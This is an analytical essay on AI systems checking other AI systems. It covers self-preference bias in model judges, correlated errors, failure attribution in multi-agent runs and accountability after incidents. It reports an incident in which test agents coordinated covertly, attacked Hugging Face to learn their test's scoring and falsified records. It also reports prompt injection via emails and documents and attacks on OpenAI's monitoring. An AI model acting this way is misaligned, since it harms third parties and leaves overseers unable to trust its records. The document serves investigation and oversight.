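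A model that writes the best answers should rank itself first, so a test for bias should compare the model's ranking of its own answer with other models' rankings of the same answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for mistaking deserved high self-rankings for bias. Claude Opus 5, for example, ranked its own answer above 99 per cent of its competitors', but the other models also ranked it highly, and by Ansari and colleagues' measure its bias was about one place. The two Qwen models rarely ranked themselves first, yet each ranked its own answers higher than the other models did.

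Even this measure doesn't show which judge was right, since doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. It also wouldn't detect a bias that all eight judges shared. They may all have favored longer answers, because answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, and nobody has shown that the longer answers were medically better.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) keeps differences in answer quality from confounding the comparison by using only answers already known to be wrong. Models judged answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the study found that every judge accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. An institution that has a model check its own work should expect the same bias.

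A checker can also misjudge a better system. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, weaker models scored too high because the key counted shared mistakes as correct. Stronger models scored too low because the key marked their correct answers wrong wherever the first model had made a mistake. So if an agency upgrades its software but keeps the old checker, the number of flags could rise even though the software makes fewer errors.

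### What a different checker adds

Even a poor checker can find errors that staff would never reach. If the agency can review 20,000 of its million decisions by hand, a random selection will contain about 400 errors. The similar checker flags 8,000 errors. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the correct decisions, staff will have 17,800 cases to review, which is fewer than the 20,000 they can handle, and will find twenty times as many errors. AI can also help people notice things they would otherwise overlook, as it seemed to do for the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy study.

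*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures a checker's value by how much more accurate the answers it passes are than all the original answers. In the agency's case, 98 per cent of all decisions are right, compared with 99.8 per cent of those the independent checker passes, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. The similar checker's gain is 0.8 points. In tests of 37 openly available models on nine kinds of problem, gains were generally largest when a model checked the work of a different model family and smallest when it checked its own work. More accurate models were also more likely to pass wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Shared blind spots may explain only part of why self-checking brings small gains. Newer models often check their work while answering, which leaves fewer errors for another check to find.

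*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares how well combinations of reviewers find 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent. However, this was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. Song had to exclude some records of doubtful origin, so the result needs repeating.

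Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Adding five weaker, openly available models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the number of independent judges it was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a separate set of safety questions, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0. An agency would have to try both kinds of panel on cases with known answers to find out whether accuracy or diversity matters more.

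A checker can also differ from the system it checks by doing a different task. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains why a model may find mistakes in its own work when it concentrates on one claim, looks up a source or compares several attempts. To check a benefits decision, the model could compare the recorded wages with the employer's payslips. This could catch the stranger's wages even if the same model had made the original decision. A different company's model would probably miss them if it only reread the same file.

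### When several institutions use one model

If five agencies use the same model and all refuse the same kind of claimant, an auditor who takes their agreement as evidence that the refusals are correct is counting one model's output five times.

Different models can also make the same mistake. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on rules for benefit eligibility and insurance cover. The models most often failed a case about a 59-year-old veteran, in which the mistake was to confuse two separate exemptions. In the tests from March 2026, no model approved anyone who was ineligible. An agency that inspected only the claims it had paid would therefore find nothing wrong, and comparing its refusals with another agency's might make it more confident in them.

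Adding more institutions doesn't solve the problem. In Hossain and colleagues' formula, any number of judges with correlation ρ are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges. With a correlation of 0.56, the limit is about 1.8. Correlations can be higher in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These are older models, but they came from three different companies.

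Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms used various language models instead, about 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same model's ranking for the same job, 75 per cent would get none. Someone rejected by all 20 firms would naturally assume that 20 employers had each found her unsuitable.

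Some of those applicants may really have been unsuitable, and using one model also had advantages. In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person, and applicants chose among their offers. Applicants who found a job got one they liked more when all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from. Among the arrangements with language models, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models from different companies. These models made more similar mistakes than randomly selected models did, but they were also more accurate. This supports using good models even if their errors overlap, but it does not support treating their agreement as independent confirmation.

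### Which part was at fault?

Suppose an agency's claims software wrongly refuses a claim, and the checking model approves the refusal. The claimant would have been paid if either system had worked correctly, so both are but-for causes of the lost payment. The but-for test therefore doesn't show the agency which system to repair, and if the two come from different vendors, each vendor can blame the other.

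The agency can learn more by testing different combinations of software and checker. It collects errors made by its own software, A, and by an alternative, B, then has its own checker, X, and an alternative, Y, review both sets. The table shows the share of errors each checker might miss and the most likely explanation.

| X on A's errors | X on B's errors | Y on A's errors | Y on B's errors | Likely fault |
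|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% | Checker X is weak |
| 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% | A makes errors that are hard to detect |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | A and X are a bad pair |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | The instructions or records are inadequate, or all the models share a blind spot |

The two sets of errors must be about equally difficult, or the agency could mistake the effect of harder cases for a fault in A. The comparison in *Verification Mirage* adjusts for difficulty.

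If every combination does badly, the agency can change the instructions and try again. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models that reviewed scientific papers found only a small fraction of 145 planted errors. Adding one sentence telling them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found. The original instructions were therefore part of the problem, though the models still missed many errors after the change. The agency should also give the checker the complete file because, as Passi and Singh note, an agent can fail to ask for information it needs or pass incomplete information to another.

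Sometimes these tests won't settle the matter. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of AI judge, built specifically for such decisions, made many of the same errors. The study lists possible reasons, including overly literal reading, conventions the instructions never stated, similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not show which were responsible. If experienced caseworkers disagree about a claim, the agency may have to clarify the rule before it can say that either system was wrong.

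The agency also needs to run the swaps on the versions that handled the original claim. *Confidently Wrong* reports that some results changed within weeks under the same instructions, with no announced update. If the agency tests today's checker on last month's refusal, the checker may flag an error it originally missed, and the agency may wrongly conclude that the checker was never at fault.

Investigators face a further difficulty if they rely on the checker's own report of what happened. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, hypothesizes that disclosure helps less when an AI system is part of the process meant to oversee it. He bases this on his own ratings of six oversight arrangements. In the agency's case, publishing the similar checker's report would reveal the 8,000 errors it flagged but not the 12,000 it passed.

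## Finding the faulty step in the records of many AI agents

An agency with one claims system and one checker can swap either of them and see which combination misses the error. When a team of AI agents handles the claim, the run may contain dozens or hundreds of steps, too many to swap one by one. An engineer usually starts with the transcript and tries to work out which agent went wrong and at which step, a task researchers call "failure attribution".

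### Two definitions of the decisive step

Suppose three agents handle a man's claim. Agent A reads a payslip for £1,200 and enters £120. Agent B reviews and approves the claim. Agent C then makes an irreversible transfer of £900 that the man isn't entitled to. C could have queried the income first, because it had the payslip and a tool for sending claims back.

Most researchers look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, write Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one. If τₜ is the run that would have followed from correcting the action at step t, the decisive step is

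t* = min { t : Z(τₜ) = 0 }.

This method applies the but-for test to each step and selects the earliest step that passes. A's entry, B's approval and C's payment all pass, because correcting any one of these would have saved the money. A's entry came first, so it is the decisive error.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. By this test, the decisive step is C's payment. Until then, the mistake could still have been caught, by B or C after A made it and by C after B's approval.

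Chen and colleagues also consider each agent's role, which could change this verdict. In their example, one agent invents a fact that a verifier should have caught two steps later. They attribute the failure to the verifier. If B's job was to check incomes and C's was only to pay, they might well attribute the failure to B, even though C could have queried the claim.

As with root causes, the better definition depends on what the engineer wants to repair. She can use the earliest error to learn that A misreads payslips, and the last missed opportunity to find where a check could catch any agent's mistakes.

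Like the but-for test, the earliest-error definition works poorly when a failure has more causes than it needed. If one agent enters the wrong income, another enters the wrong bank account and nobody checks, correcting only one entry doesn't make the run succeed, so the run has no decisive error. *DCFA* (2026) contrasts searching for one decisive error with listing every mistake in a run, and prefers the single error as the most useful place for a repair, but the list would be more useful for a run like this one.

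### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of language-model agents. Each annotation identifies the responsible agent and the decisive step, and explains the choice in plain language. Magentic-One, a team whose roles people designed, produced 58 of the failures, and teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for each task produced the other 126. The tasks come from two collections of questions for testing AI assistants, so they are very different from processing benefit claims.

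The original methods gave the transcript to a language model, which either read it all at once, went through it step by step until it found the error, or repeatedly narrowed the search to the half it judged to contain the error. The table compares these methods with some of the best results of 2026. The figures come from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), except for the last two rows, which come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

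| Method | Right agent, hand-designed teams | Right step, hand-designed teams | Right agent, automatic teams | Right step, automatic teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole transcript at once (2025) | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step (2025) | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Repeated halving (2025) | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| CHIEF, by Wang and colleagues (2026) | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
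| EMFA, by Liao and colleagues (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompt only (2026) | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompt only (2026) | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |

On the automatic teams, all three original methods found the faulty step less often than random choice. They did better at identifying the agent responsible, which is easier because a run has far fewer agents than steps. By 2026, the best methods found the faulty step in about half of the runs by automatic teams and about a third of those by hand-designed teams, whose transcripts are longer.

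The differences between the leading methods are small. EMFA's lead over CHIEF on the hand-designed teams amounts to two runs out of 58. Wang and colleagues also report higher figures for CHIEF than those in the table, including 52.0 per cent of steps on the automatic teams, which would put it ahead of EMFA there. The experiments may have differed in ways that favour one method, such as whether the model was given the correct answer to the task. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with test sets of only 28 and 63 runs, so the last two rows aren't directly comparable with the rest.

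Even so, recent models with an ordinary prompt do about as well as EMFA, whose main results use the much older GPT-4o. Some of the progress since 2025 has probably come from better models rather than better attribution methods. But combining the two isn't straightforward. When Liao and colleagues ran EMFA on three newer, openly available models, it found the right step less often than with GPT-4o.

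### What the transcript leaves out

The Who&When transcripts contain each agent's outputs but not its inputs. An engineer who can see only that C paid £900 can't tell whether C received the wrong income or misread the right one. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failures and concluded that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause of at least 21 per cent of them from outputs alone.

Chen and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs by three systems. It records each agent's instructions and inputs, the messages between agents and the results from their tools. An AI investigator that could search the full transcripts identified the agent at fault 65.9 per cent of the time and the faulty step 30.3 per cent of the time. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to about 54 and 17 per cent. An agency that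 stores only its agents' outputs would lose much of its ability to find a faulty step, even if it could still often identify the agent.

### How a causal graph narrows the search

Wang and colleagues' method, CHIEF, uses language models to turn the transcript into a graph of what depended on what. It doesn't run the agents again.

The method first divides the run into subtasks, such as establishing the man's income, checking his eligibility and paying him. The model uses worked solutions to similar tasks, then compares its division with the transcript and corrects any mismatch. For each subtask, it lists each agent's observations, thoughts, actions and results. It links each step to the later steps that used its output. In the man's case, the £120 would pass from A to B and then to C.

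Next, a model writes a standard for each subtask, covering its goal, what it needs from earlier subtasks, the evidence to check and what counts as success. For the income subtask, the standard might be that the recorded figure matches the payslip. The model then works backwards from the last subtask, comparing what happened with the standard. It looks closely only at the subtasks that fell short, then at the agents in them whose work seems wrong, and finally at those agents' steps, so it can skip most of a long transcript.

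Several suspicious steps usually remain, most of them consequences of an earlier one. If a step received correct inputs and produced a wrong output, CHIEF places the error there. If the inputs were already wrong, it traces the data back to where the value first became wrong. B and C both relied on the £120, while A had a correct payslip, so CHIEF would presumably choose A. It also rules out any error that a later step corrected.

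Agents that get stuck in loops need separate treatment, because each repetition looks like the last. CHIEF attributes the failure to the planning agent if it kept giving the same instruction despite repeated errors. If the planner tried new approaches but another agent kept failing to carry them out, CHIEF attributes the failure to that agent. Loops seem to be a common cause of failure. When Liao and colleagues removed the loop search from EMFA, its step-level accuracy on the automatic teams fell from 50 to 33 per cent.

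The standards are probably the weakest part of CHIEF. If the model that writes them misunderstands a benefit rule, it will look for the error in the wrong place. The worked solutions that guide that model come from the same two collections as the Who&When tasks. A benefits agency would have to write its own solutions, and the method might do worse if they matched the agency's tasks less closely.

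CHIEF also does not test whether correcting the chosen step would have made the run succeed. EMFA asks a model to judge this for up to four candidate steps, and Liao and colleagues point out that the annotators of the Who&When benchmark also relied on judgement rather than reruns. A high score on Who&When therefore shows that a method agrees with the annotators, who could be wrong about what a correction would have done.

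### Finding the step in a model's activations

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested whether small models do badly at this task because they lack the necessary information or because the information doesn't reach their answers. They used seven openly available models with up to 7 billion parameters. While a model read a transcript, the researchers recorded its activations at the end of each step. They then trained a "linear probe", a simple formula that gives each step a score:

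s(x) = w·x + b.

Here x is the list of activations for the step, rescaled to a common range. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that faulty steps score higher than the others. On a new transcript, the probe predicts that the step with the highest score is the faulty one.

The probes identified the faulty step much more often than the models' own answers did. On the automatic teams, Qwen 7B with the best prompt identified the right step 14.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for the probe. On the hand-designed teams, the figures were 7.1 and 28.6 per cent.

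Zheng and colleagues then tried to improve the answers themselves, with a technique called "grafting". A language model contains many attention heads, components that each determine which parts of a text the model draws on. The researchers identified some heads that tended to focus on the faulty step and others that strongly influenced which step number the model gave. On a new transcript, they choose a step by a vote among the heads that focus on faults, then adjust the heads that influence the answer to favour that step. Grafting raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2 per cent on the automatic teams, but only to 10.7 per cent on the hand-designed ones.

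Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the faulty step but fail to report it. This may be too strong, because the probe learned from annotated failures, and activations also reflect where a step comes in the transcript and which agent took it. If annotators often blamed a planner's early steps, for example, the probe could learn to pick those steps without detecting any error. Comparing the probe with a formula that used only each step's position and the agent's name would help to settle this. Grafting doesn't remove the doubt, since the researchers also used annotated failures to choose the heads.

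An agency that rents a model usually can't read the model's activations. It may not need to, because GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better with an ordinary prompt than Qwen 7B did with a probe.

### When experts disagree about the step

All these accuracy figures treat the annotators' choice as correct. Before Chen and colleagues' annotators discussed the cases, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The annotators then settled the uncertain cases together, but when a method chose a different step from theirs, that choice may sometimes have been reasonable too.

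Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows how this can happen. The task included a limit of a five-minute walk. The agent in charge dealt with this requirement at step 14, the agent searching the web overlooked it at step 16, and the failure appeared at step 19. Even with the full transcript, people could disagree about whether the instruction at step 14 was incomplete or the search was careless, because that depends on how much the searching agent should have worked out for itself.

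The two definitions add to the confusion. If a model is trained on annotations that mark the earliest error, its answer about A would be wrong on a benchmark that marks the point of no return.

Long transcripts make annotation expensive as well as uncertain. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that finding the decisive step may require considerable subject expertise, and proposes learning from failed runs without step-by-step annotations. AI investigators also have trouble with length, since an error at step 3 may not become visible until step 120. Liao and colleagues divided the hand-designed teams' runs into six groups by length, from 5–16 steps to 113–130. EMFA's step-level accuracy did not fall much in the longer groups, but both EMFA and CHIEF were worse at naming the agent at fault in some of them. Each group had only 9 to 11 runs, so this is weak evidence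 about any particular length.

### Why one rerun settles little

The most direct way to test whether a suspected step caused the failure is to correct it and run the agents again. But language models' answers vary, so a single result may be due to chance.

Suppose B catches 60 per cent of wrong incomes, and C queries 10 per cent of those that B misses. If the agents run again with A's wrong entry still in place, they will pay the right amount with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. One successful run after the engineer corrects an unrelated step is therefore weak evidence that she has found the fault, because the run would have succeeded 64 per cent of the time without her correction. Ten successes in a row would be much better evidence, because they would happen only about 1 per cent of the time (0.64¹⁰) if the correction made no difference. A single failure after a correction doesn't rule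 out the corrected step as the fault, since the agents may have made a new mistake.

By rerunning the system enough times from each point in the transcript, the engineer could estimate how the chance of a correct payment changed. Suppose A enters the right income 95 per cent of the time and the payment is always correct when it does.

| Point in the run | Chance of a correct payment | Drop |
|---|---|---|
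| Before A's entry | 98.2% | |
| After A's wrong entry | 64% | 34.2 points |
| After B's approval | 10% | 54 points |
| After C's payment | 0% | 10 points |

The largest drop is at B's approval, although A made the earliest error and C's payment is the point of no return. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses a related idea, giving each step a reward score and predicting that the lowest-scoring step is the decisive error. This avoids repeated reruns, but the accuracy of the prediction depends on the scores.

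Chance also makes the definitions less precise. After B's approval, the claim still had a 10 per cent chance of going right. An engineer who considered anything below 20 per cent hopeless would put the point of no return at B's approval instead of C's payment.

Reruns also need a safe copy of everything the agents used, because rerunning the live system could send the man another £900. Chen and colleagues supply such copies with TraceElephant. Their AI investigator proposed steps that were likely to be faulty, then tested them by rerunning the system from each one. This raised its accuracy at finding the faulty step from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, and at finding the responsible agent from 65.9 to 66.7 per cent. The improvement is modest, but it would probably have been larger if annotators had also used reruns to decide which steps were faulty.

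### The OpenAI–Hugging Face investigation

After a serious incident, an investigator may face records much longer than the benchmark transcripts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These agents weren't running an institution, so the incident is weak evidence about how an AI-run office would fail. It is useful evidence about diagnosis because outside researchers investigated it with unusually good access.

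OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, they shut down the affected service and made changes, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The company accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

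METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, in what order and for what reasons. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so the investigators couldn't rerun those agents with one thing changed.

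OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a permanent right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

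### How much of the record they had

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much the transcripts missed, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those fifteen. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

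For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and selected every agent transcript from the tests that mentioned the board during the relevant week. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators repeated their test and identified the likely author of 99 of 100 random messages. One miss in 100 is consistent with up to about 5 per cent of the authors being absent.

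They substantially rewrote their report after each return visit, so the missing transcripts had clearly mattered. A benefits agency could test its own records the same way, by picking payments at random from its bank statements and checking how many it could trace to an agent's transcript. If it started with the transcripts instead, it would never find a payment that had none.

Even in the final records, many transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity. METR estimates that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of what happened on the board, and agents had also communicated elsewhere. Some agents had falsified parts of their own records, apparently only in small tests, and the investigators couldn't rule out others they had missed.

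The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, either. The investigators estimated it from the moments when an agent saw a clock, filling in the steps between. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the others, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. Such errors make it harder to find the earliest mistake. In the Who&When runs, exactly one agent acts at each step, so the order is known. Hundreds of agents working in parallel don't act in a single sequence, and two of them can make the same mistake independently.

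### AI investigators reading about AI agents

The investigators had six days to analyze 1,300 transcripts, many of which contained millions of tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. That was too much for anyone to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check.

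METR reports that one analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively.

Sol's misses were harder to find than its false alarms, as with other checking models. It searched every transcript for agents that considered alerting a human and returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real. Finding any cases it had missed would have meant reading the transcripts.

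About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were using a model to examine its own conduct. Besides the risk of shared errors, Sol might have misled them on purpose. They noticed no deception but weren't confident they would have detected it, and METR states that it could not rule it out. The investigators could have reduced this risk by having a different company's model repeat some of the searches, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read confidential transcripts.

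METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. It is therefore less sure of its findings than it would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. But without AI, the investigators could have read only a tiny part of the record and might never have learned how the agents' projects were related.

### What the investigation left out

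The investigators established a detailed sequence of events and a plausible motive. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The design of the test contributed, because its creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough resources to run for days.

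This explains why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not why they were willing to attack another company to do it. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how OpenAI could correct it, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs. It covered only events from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

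Those earlier boards may be part of the explanation. OpenAI reports that the agents that started the July board ran on a model that had trained while such a board was accidentally available. One researcher also told the METR team that the agents' training had sometimes included collaborating with other agents, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. Testing either idea would require running versions of the model from before and after the relevant training on the same tasks many times and comparing the results.

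## Records, investigators and legal responsibility

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the Hugging Face attack, and it controlled what they could see and publish. Most people harmed by an automated decision will not be invited to investigate it. Finding the fault then depends on which records the institution kept and who has the power to demand them. Even when investigators find the fault, they may disagree about who is responsible. A court may also have to rule before anyone knows the cause.

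### The records behind one wrong payment

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to pay rent grants. On 3 March the agent sends a woman's £900 grant to her former landlord. Her file includes a letter with her new landlord's bank details, but the payments database still lists the former landlord's. She learns of the mistake ten weeks later, when her new landlord threatens to evict her.

Ezell and colleagues would look for three kinds of cause. System factors are features of the agent that are present in every task, including its training, the developer's standing instructions and the "scaffolding" (ordinary code that carries information between the model and its tools). Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a misleading document. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did with its inputs. It may have overlooked or misunderstood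 something, chosen badly or carried out a good choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

| What may have happened | Kind of factor | Record that would reveal it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standing instructions told the agent to prefer bank details already on file | System | The instructions in force on 3 March | Rewrite the instructions |
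| The scaffolding cut off the letter before the page with the new details | System | The text that entered the scaffolding and the text that reached the model | Raise the length limit |
| The database search returned only the older of two entries | Contextual | The search result and the database's contents that day | Repair the search tool |
| Hidden text in the letter told the agent to use the old account | Contextual | The letter exactly as the agent received it | Filter incoming documents |
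| The agent received both accounts and chose the wrong one | Cognitive | The agent's full inputs, written reasoning and payment command | Test it on similar files and add a check |

All five causes produce the same bank transfer, so the agency can't use its payment records to tell which one occurred. Searching the database again may not help either, because staff may have corrected it since March. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it. Rerunning the case would also require the original model and its settings.

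Many of these records disappear quickly. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Under a 30-day limit, the woman's records would have been deleted about six weeks before she complained. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for agents that handle money. A benefits agency could reasonably keep its logs for at least as long as claimants have to appeal, but it would have to protect the bank details and medical letters in them for all that time.

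Outsiders can rarely fill the gap from public information. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from what it published whether the model had misidentified the email's hidden commands as the user's own or had identified them as someone else's and followed them anyway. Public databases of AI incidents have the same limitation, because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports.

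### What air-crash investigators can demand

Ezell and colleagues borrow partly from aviation, where investigators commonly classify causes at four ascending levels: the crew's unsafe acts, working conditions, supervision and the organisation. Aviation also has legal arrangements that AI lacks. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors must run their inquiries separately.

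In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can compel companies to hand over evidence. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of civil suits for damages, so victims who sue must prove their case with other evidence. Annex 13 also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes, unless an authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it may do to future investigations. These rules give people more reason to be candid. A caseworker who had stopped checking the rent agent's payments might admit it to a safety investigator, but probably not to someone who could dismiss her.

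Compulsory access can't recover evidence that no longer exists. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it in time after the landing, so it recorded over the accident.

The comparison with aviation is weaker in other respects. A plane crash is obvious, but the woman's payment looked normal to the agency for ten weeks. Crashes are also rare enough for a small group of experts to examine the serious ones, while wrong payments would be too common for that. And when officials conceal a fault they know about, as one did during Robodebt, an investigation that assigns no blame is inadequate, and a second inquiry with the power to punish is needed.

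### METR's proposals and the objections to them

In July 2026 METR proposed that AI companies handle incidents in a way closer to aviation's practice. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log incidents in which agents clearly violate the intentions of their developers and users. Independent researchers would lead, or at least review, in-depth investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were running, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fix would work.

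Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR had much less access in the Hugging Face case.

Companies can object that their training data and methods are trade secrets, and that transcripts may contain customers' private information. Aviation solves this problem by giving investigators access to everything and restricting what they may reveal. This works only if someone other than the company decides what stays secret. Ezell and colleagues add that confidential findings do little for public accountability unless the investigators publish part of the data or regular reports on trends.

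Cost is a harder problem. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter initial inquiries to establish basic facts. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents at large developers. Investigating each with three people for two months would take 22 person-years. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could afford some of these investigations, but the money must also pay for its other research, so someone would have to choose which incidents to investigate fully.

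Investigators' independence depends mostly on who grants them access, as METR's concern about future invitations showed. Government investigators could have a legal right to access but, as Ezell and colleagues warn, might lack the expertise. A regulator could address this by appointing outside specialists and letting them use its powers.

The records must also be genuine. On 6 October METR argued that AI systems may start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any security-critical system. Later that month it reported that two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. As a simple precaution, an agency can store logs where the AI agent that produces them can't edit them.

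METR's proposals concern agents that disobey. An agent that applied Robodebt's averaging rule would do what its developers and users intended, so nobody would log an incident.

### When the cause is known and responsibility is not

Suppose investigators find that the scaffolding cut off the woman's letter. A programmer at the vendor had set a limit of ten pages, which was enough for every sample he received. The agency's project manager had sent him only short samples. A tester had checked that payments went out, but not who received them. A supervisor had approved the payment, along with 400 others that day.

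In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In the woman's case each person made a small and perhaps excusable mistake, yet she may lose her home. More facts won't necessarily help, since the investigators already know what everyone did.

We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can know and control what it will do. But a machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that blaming them for such actions would be unjust, and that no one else is left to blame.

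His argument is strongest when a machine fails in a way that nobody had reason to imagine, but it seems too generous for most institutional failures. The agency could easily have predicted that some grants would go astray, even if it couldn't have predicted that this woman's would. It still chose to use the agent and how much to spend on checking.

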